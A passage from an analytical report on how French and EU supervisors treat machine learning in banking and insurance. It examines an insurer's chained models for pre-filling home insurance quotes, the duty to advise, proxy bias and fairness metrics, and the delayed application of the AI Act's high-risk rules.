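The ECB went further in July 2025, when it added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. Banks may use these techniques, but the models must be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. The ECB said in the accompanying Q&A that the industry had asked for clarification. The guide covers the banks the ECB supervises directly, and its June 2026 revision kept the section, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal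 models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

Some researchers still see the demand for explanations as an obstacle. *SHARC* (2026), a paper on models of market risk, argues that capital rules in Europe and the United States limit the use of Gaussian process regression, a machine-learning method, however well it predicts. The paper presents SHAP as a way round the problem. SHAP could show a supervisor which risks drive an estimate, but not whether the estimate is right.

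A hybrid like the consultancy's should pass the ECB's test fairly easily, because it adds little complexity to a logistic regression. The bank's household-equipment score would be harder to justify if the bank wanted to use it to calculate its capital requirements. The bank would have to show that a gain of a few Gini points was worth using a model that its own staff could understand only through SHAP.

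## Pre-filled home insurance quotes and the protection of customers

The last of the five cases was a tool the insurer used to pre-fill home insurance quotes for existing customers, such as car policyholders. Each quote showed a "from" price before the customer had answered any questions. Dupont and colleagues report that the tool was in production. The insurer ran the models at regular intervals and used the results in emails with a link to the quote, in telephone sales campaigns and when customers called.

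### Five predictions in a row

The tool predicted five items in this order:

1. house or flat
2. owner or tenant
3. number of rooms
4. optional cover for valuables
5. year of construction

Most of the data described the neighbourhood. INSEE, the French statistics office, supplied the local proportions of houses and homeowners, the average floor area and the average income. A commercial supplier provided the area and perimeter of buildings, which helped distinguish houses from flats. For the same purpose, the tool analysed the text of the customer's postal address and used their email address.

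Each prediction became an input for the ones after it. This helps when the early predictions are right, because someone who lives in a house is more likely to own it and to have several bedrooms, but it also passes errors on. Suppose a customer rents a two-room flat in a converted villa on a street of family homes. The models predict that she lives in a house, and therefore that she owns it and has five rooms, so the first error leads to two more. Correcting the first may not correct the others, since the insurer ran the models in advance and the form presumably could not recalculate the predictions.

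The insurer's team classified the first three items correctly 90% of the time, with an error of one room allowed. It is unclear from the paper whether this figure applies to each item or to all three together. If it applies to all three together, 10% of quotes contained at least one error. If it applies to each item, the share was between 10% (when all the errors fall on the same customers) and 30% (when they never coincide). The lower end is more likely because the predictions were chained.

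The margin of error allowed for the number of rooms is generous, because a quote for three rooms counts as correct for a home with four. The paper gives no accuracy figures for valuables or the year of construction. It also does not compare the tool with a simple guess, such as the most common type of home in the district.

### The duty to advise

The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive requires sellers of insurance to act honestly and in the customer's best interests. Home insurance must be consistent with the needs the customer has expressed, and the seller must explain why it is proposing a particular product. Dupont and colleagues accept that an insurer may use machine learning to choose whom to contact, provided it selects people by their needs and not by their ability to pay. The two can be hard to separate because average local income, one of the tool's inputs, may help predict both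 who owns valuables and who can afford extra cover.

A pre-filled form can discourage customers from saying what they need. The authors add that customers may treat a tool they find effective as advice on what to buy, even if nobody designed it to give advice.

Customers may also stop checking the pre-filled facts. If the model enters three rooms for a home with five and the customer doesn't notice, the mistake becomes her false declaration. Under Article L113-9 of the French Insurance Code, the insurer can reduce the payout on a claim when a customer has understated the risk in good faith. If she paid €160 a year and the correct premium was €200, she would receive only 80% of the normal payout, because of an error by the insurer's own model. She could argue that the insurer had failed in its duty to advise, and "Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance" warns of such disputes. If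 many errors favour customers, the insurer's premiums will also be too low.

The box for valuables shows how much a default matters. At first the insurer ticked it in every quote, and 60% of customers unticked it. The insurer then used the model to set the default. This was an improvement, because the old default was wrong for at least 60% of customers and probably for some others who had not noticed it.

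Still, whether to insure her jewellery is the customer's decision, while the rest of the form covers facts such as whether she lives in a flat. Leaving the box empty and asking her would have been simpler and closer to the purpose of the law, though the insurer might have made fewer sales.

The insurer also added a pop-up window that asked customers to check the quote and correct it if necessary. This is sensible, but many people close such windows without reading them. On the telephone, an adviser has to ask customers to check the quote. The compliance team also compared the needs customers had expressed with the risks declared in the final quote. This check finds contradictions, but the team has little to compare when a customer accepts every entry without comment.

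A better test would be to call a sample of new policyholders and check the facts about their homes. If the model had been wrong about the type of home for 10% of the sample, and only 4% of the sample had corrected it, the other 6% would have policies based on a false declaration.

### Confirmation or explanation

The insurer did not think it very important to explain individual predictions to customers and wanted to ask them to confirm the entries instead. But Dupont and colleagues proposed that explanations of pre-filled quotes be at level 2 (justification) for the customer and level 3 (approximation) for internal controllers and auditors. They cited the risks of misinforming customers, failing in the duty to advise and discriminating. According to Dupont, one respondent to the consultation likewise thought that explanations for consumers should be at level 2 or 3 by default.

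The insurer has the better argument on matters of fact. A customer knows whether she lives in a flat, so it would not help her to learn that the model relied on the share of houses nearby.

The valuables cover is harder to defend in this way, because the seller must give a reason for what it proposes. An accurate explanation of the model's prediction might be that incomes in her district are above average, but that wouldn't give her a reason to buy the cover. The seller would still have to find out what she owns and whether she wants to insure it.

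The insurer saw a need to explain the model's predictions, especially its errors, to the staff who monitored the tool and checked compliance. But the workshop did not explore explanations for internal control or audit, so it did not test the proposed level 3.

The ACPR returned to explainability in *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), its slides for a meeting with the industry on 1 July. It criticises the habit of treating explainability as a purely technical matter and neglecting how the audience receives an explanation, warns that explanations can mislead people, and invites firms to a new series of workshops on the subject.

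### Bias and forbidden variables

Insurers may not use certain variables to set prices. In *Test-Achats* (2011), for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against charging men and women different prices. The home insurer therefore had to make sure that its models did not contain forbidden variables and could not infer them from other data.

Preventing a model from inferring a sensitive variable such as sex is much harder than deleting that variable from the data. The ACPR's slides illustrate this with research on car insurance, in which the frequency of claims was 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women. Even without sex as an input, a logistic regression with only two variables produced a marked difference between men and women. With ten, it almost reconstructed the missing variable. In the home insurance tool, the email address is an obvious possible proxy, because many addresses contain a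 first name, which usually reveals sex, and a surname, which may hint at origin. The 2020 paper reports no results from a check for this.

In 2020, few firms did much more than leave out sensitive variables, an approach that Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) now call largely obsolete in *L’équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier*. Dupont and colleagues found that only a few had begun to detect and correct bias in their models. The rest analysed fairness no further than they had with traditional methods, and often ignored the possibility that a model would amplify bias already in the data. Dupont and colleagues attributed this to the relative immaturity of AI and to firms' decision to start with less critical processes.

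Respondents to the consultation described several tests for bias, such as comparing error rates between groups, but said a firm can test only on variables it holds, such as age or nationality. A bank that doesn't record its customers' ethnic origin could truthfully report that it had found no ethnic bias, even if its model was biased. Methods for correcting bias in models were less mature than methods for correcting it in data. Several respondents opposed systematic correction, arguing that some socio-economic differences are real and that firms need to take them into account.

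One respondent wanted the ACPR and the CNIL, the French data protection authority, to define measures of fairness, preferably together. The choice of measure can affect who gets a loan, for example. Suppose 80 out of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 out of 100 in another. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so it makes no errors in either group, but the approval rates are 80% and 60%. To approve 70% of both groups, the bank would have to refuse ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would default.

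Chhun and colleagues explain that when risk differs between groups, a model cannot achieve equal approval rates, equal error rates and equally reliable decisions at once. They want firms to choose openly between these aims and to involve management as well as data scientists in the choice. Their paper is a basis for discussion and not an official ACPR position. It draws on workshops held in 2025, where banks and insurers again asked supervisors to clarify the rules.

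### The AI Act and the ACPR's role in late 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by use in Annex III. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers systems for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The table shows how these points and the European Commission's draft guidelines, as the ACPR summarised them in July 2026, apply to the workshops.

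| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and money-laundering alerts | No | They do not assess creditworthiness or price insurance |
| Consumer credit scores | Yes | Point 5(b) |
| Credit scores for companies | No | Point 5(b) covers only natural persons |
| The consultancy's default models | Depends on the use | Yes for decisions on loans to individuals, no if a bank uses them only to calculate capital |
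| Home insurance quotes | No | Point 5(c) covers only life and health insurance |

A bank cannot take its consumer scores off the list by having an employee confirm each decision, because under the draft guidelines only the system's intended purpose determines whether it is listed.

The consultancy's hybrid consists mainly of a logistic regression. According to the ACPR, it was still uncertain in July 2026 whether such models count as AI under the Act. The ECB and the European banking and insurance authorities had tried and failed to have this changed in the 2026 amendment. If logistic regressions fall outside the definition, a bank could avoid the high-risk rules by choosing one over a more complex model.

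These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act through *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July and postponed the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The amendment also partly addresses the respondents' concern about missing variables. The Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process certain sensitive data to find and correct bias. According to the ACPR's slides, the final compromise extends this permission to firms that use such systems, and to other AI systems and models, where strictly necessary. This removes a legal obstacle, but a firm that has never collected the data still has none to use in testing for bias.

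The ACPR expects to enforce the Act for the financial uses in Annex III as a "market surveillance authority". A French government plan published by two departments of the economy ministry (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025) would give it this role for financial services provided by financial institutions, if Parliament approves. In July 2026 the ACPR still described its appointment as an assumption.

Parliament had still not adopted the earlier bill when the government tabled a new one, according to actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*. The new bill has 52 articles and also deals with the AI Act. The official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, dates from 25 November 2026 and lists no parliamentary steps, so the ACPR appears to still be waiting for its formal powers under the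 Act.

The supervisor is preparing an audit method with four priorities: performance and robustness, explainability, fairness, and cybersecurity and privacy. Fairness has become more important since the 2020 paper, which covered it under data treatment.

The home insurance tool would not be covered by the high-risk rules even after December 2027. The ACPR can already supervise such tools under the rules on selling insurance, which apply whatever technology a firm uses. But the ACPR acknowledges in its July slides that it does not yet use its existing powers over AI, and that financial firms' most common uses of AI are not among those classed as high-risk.
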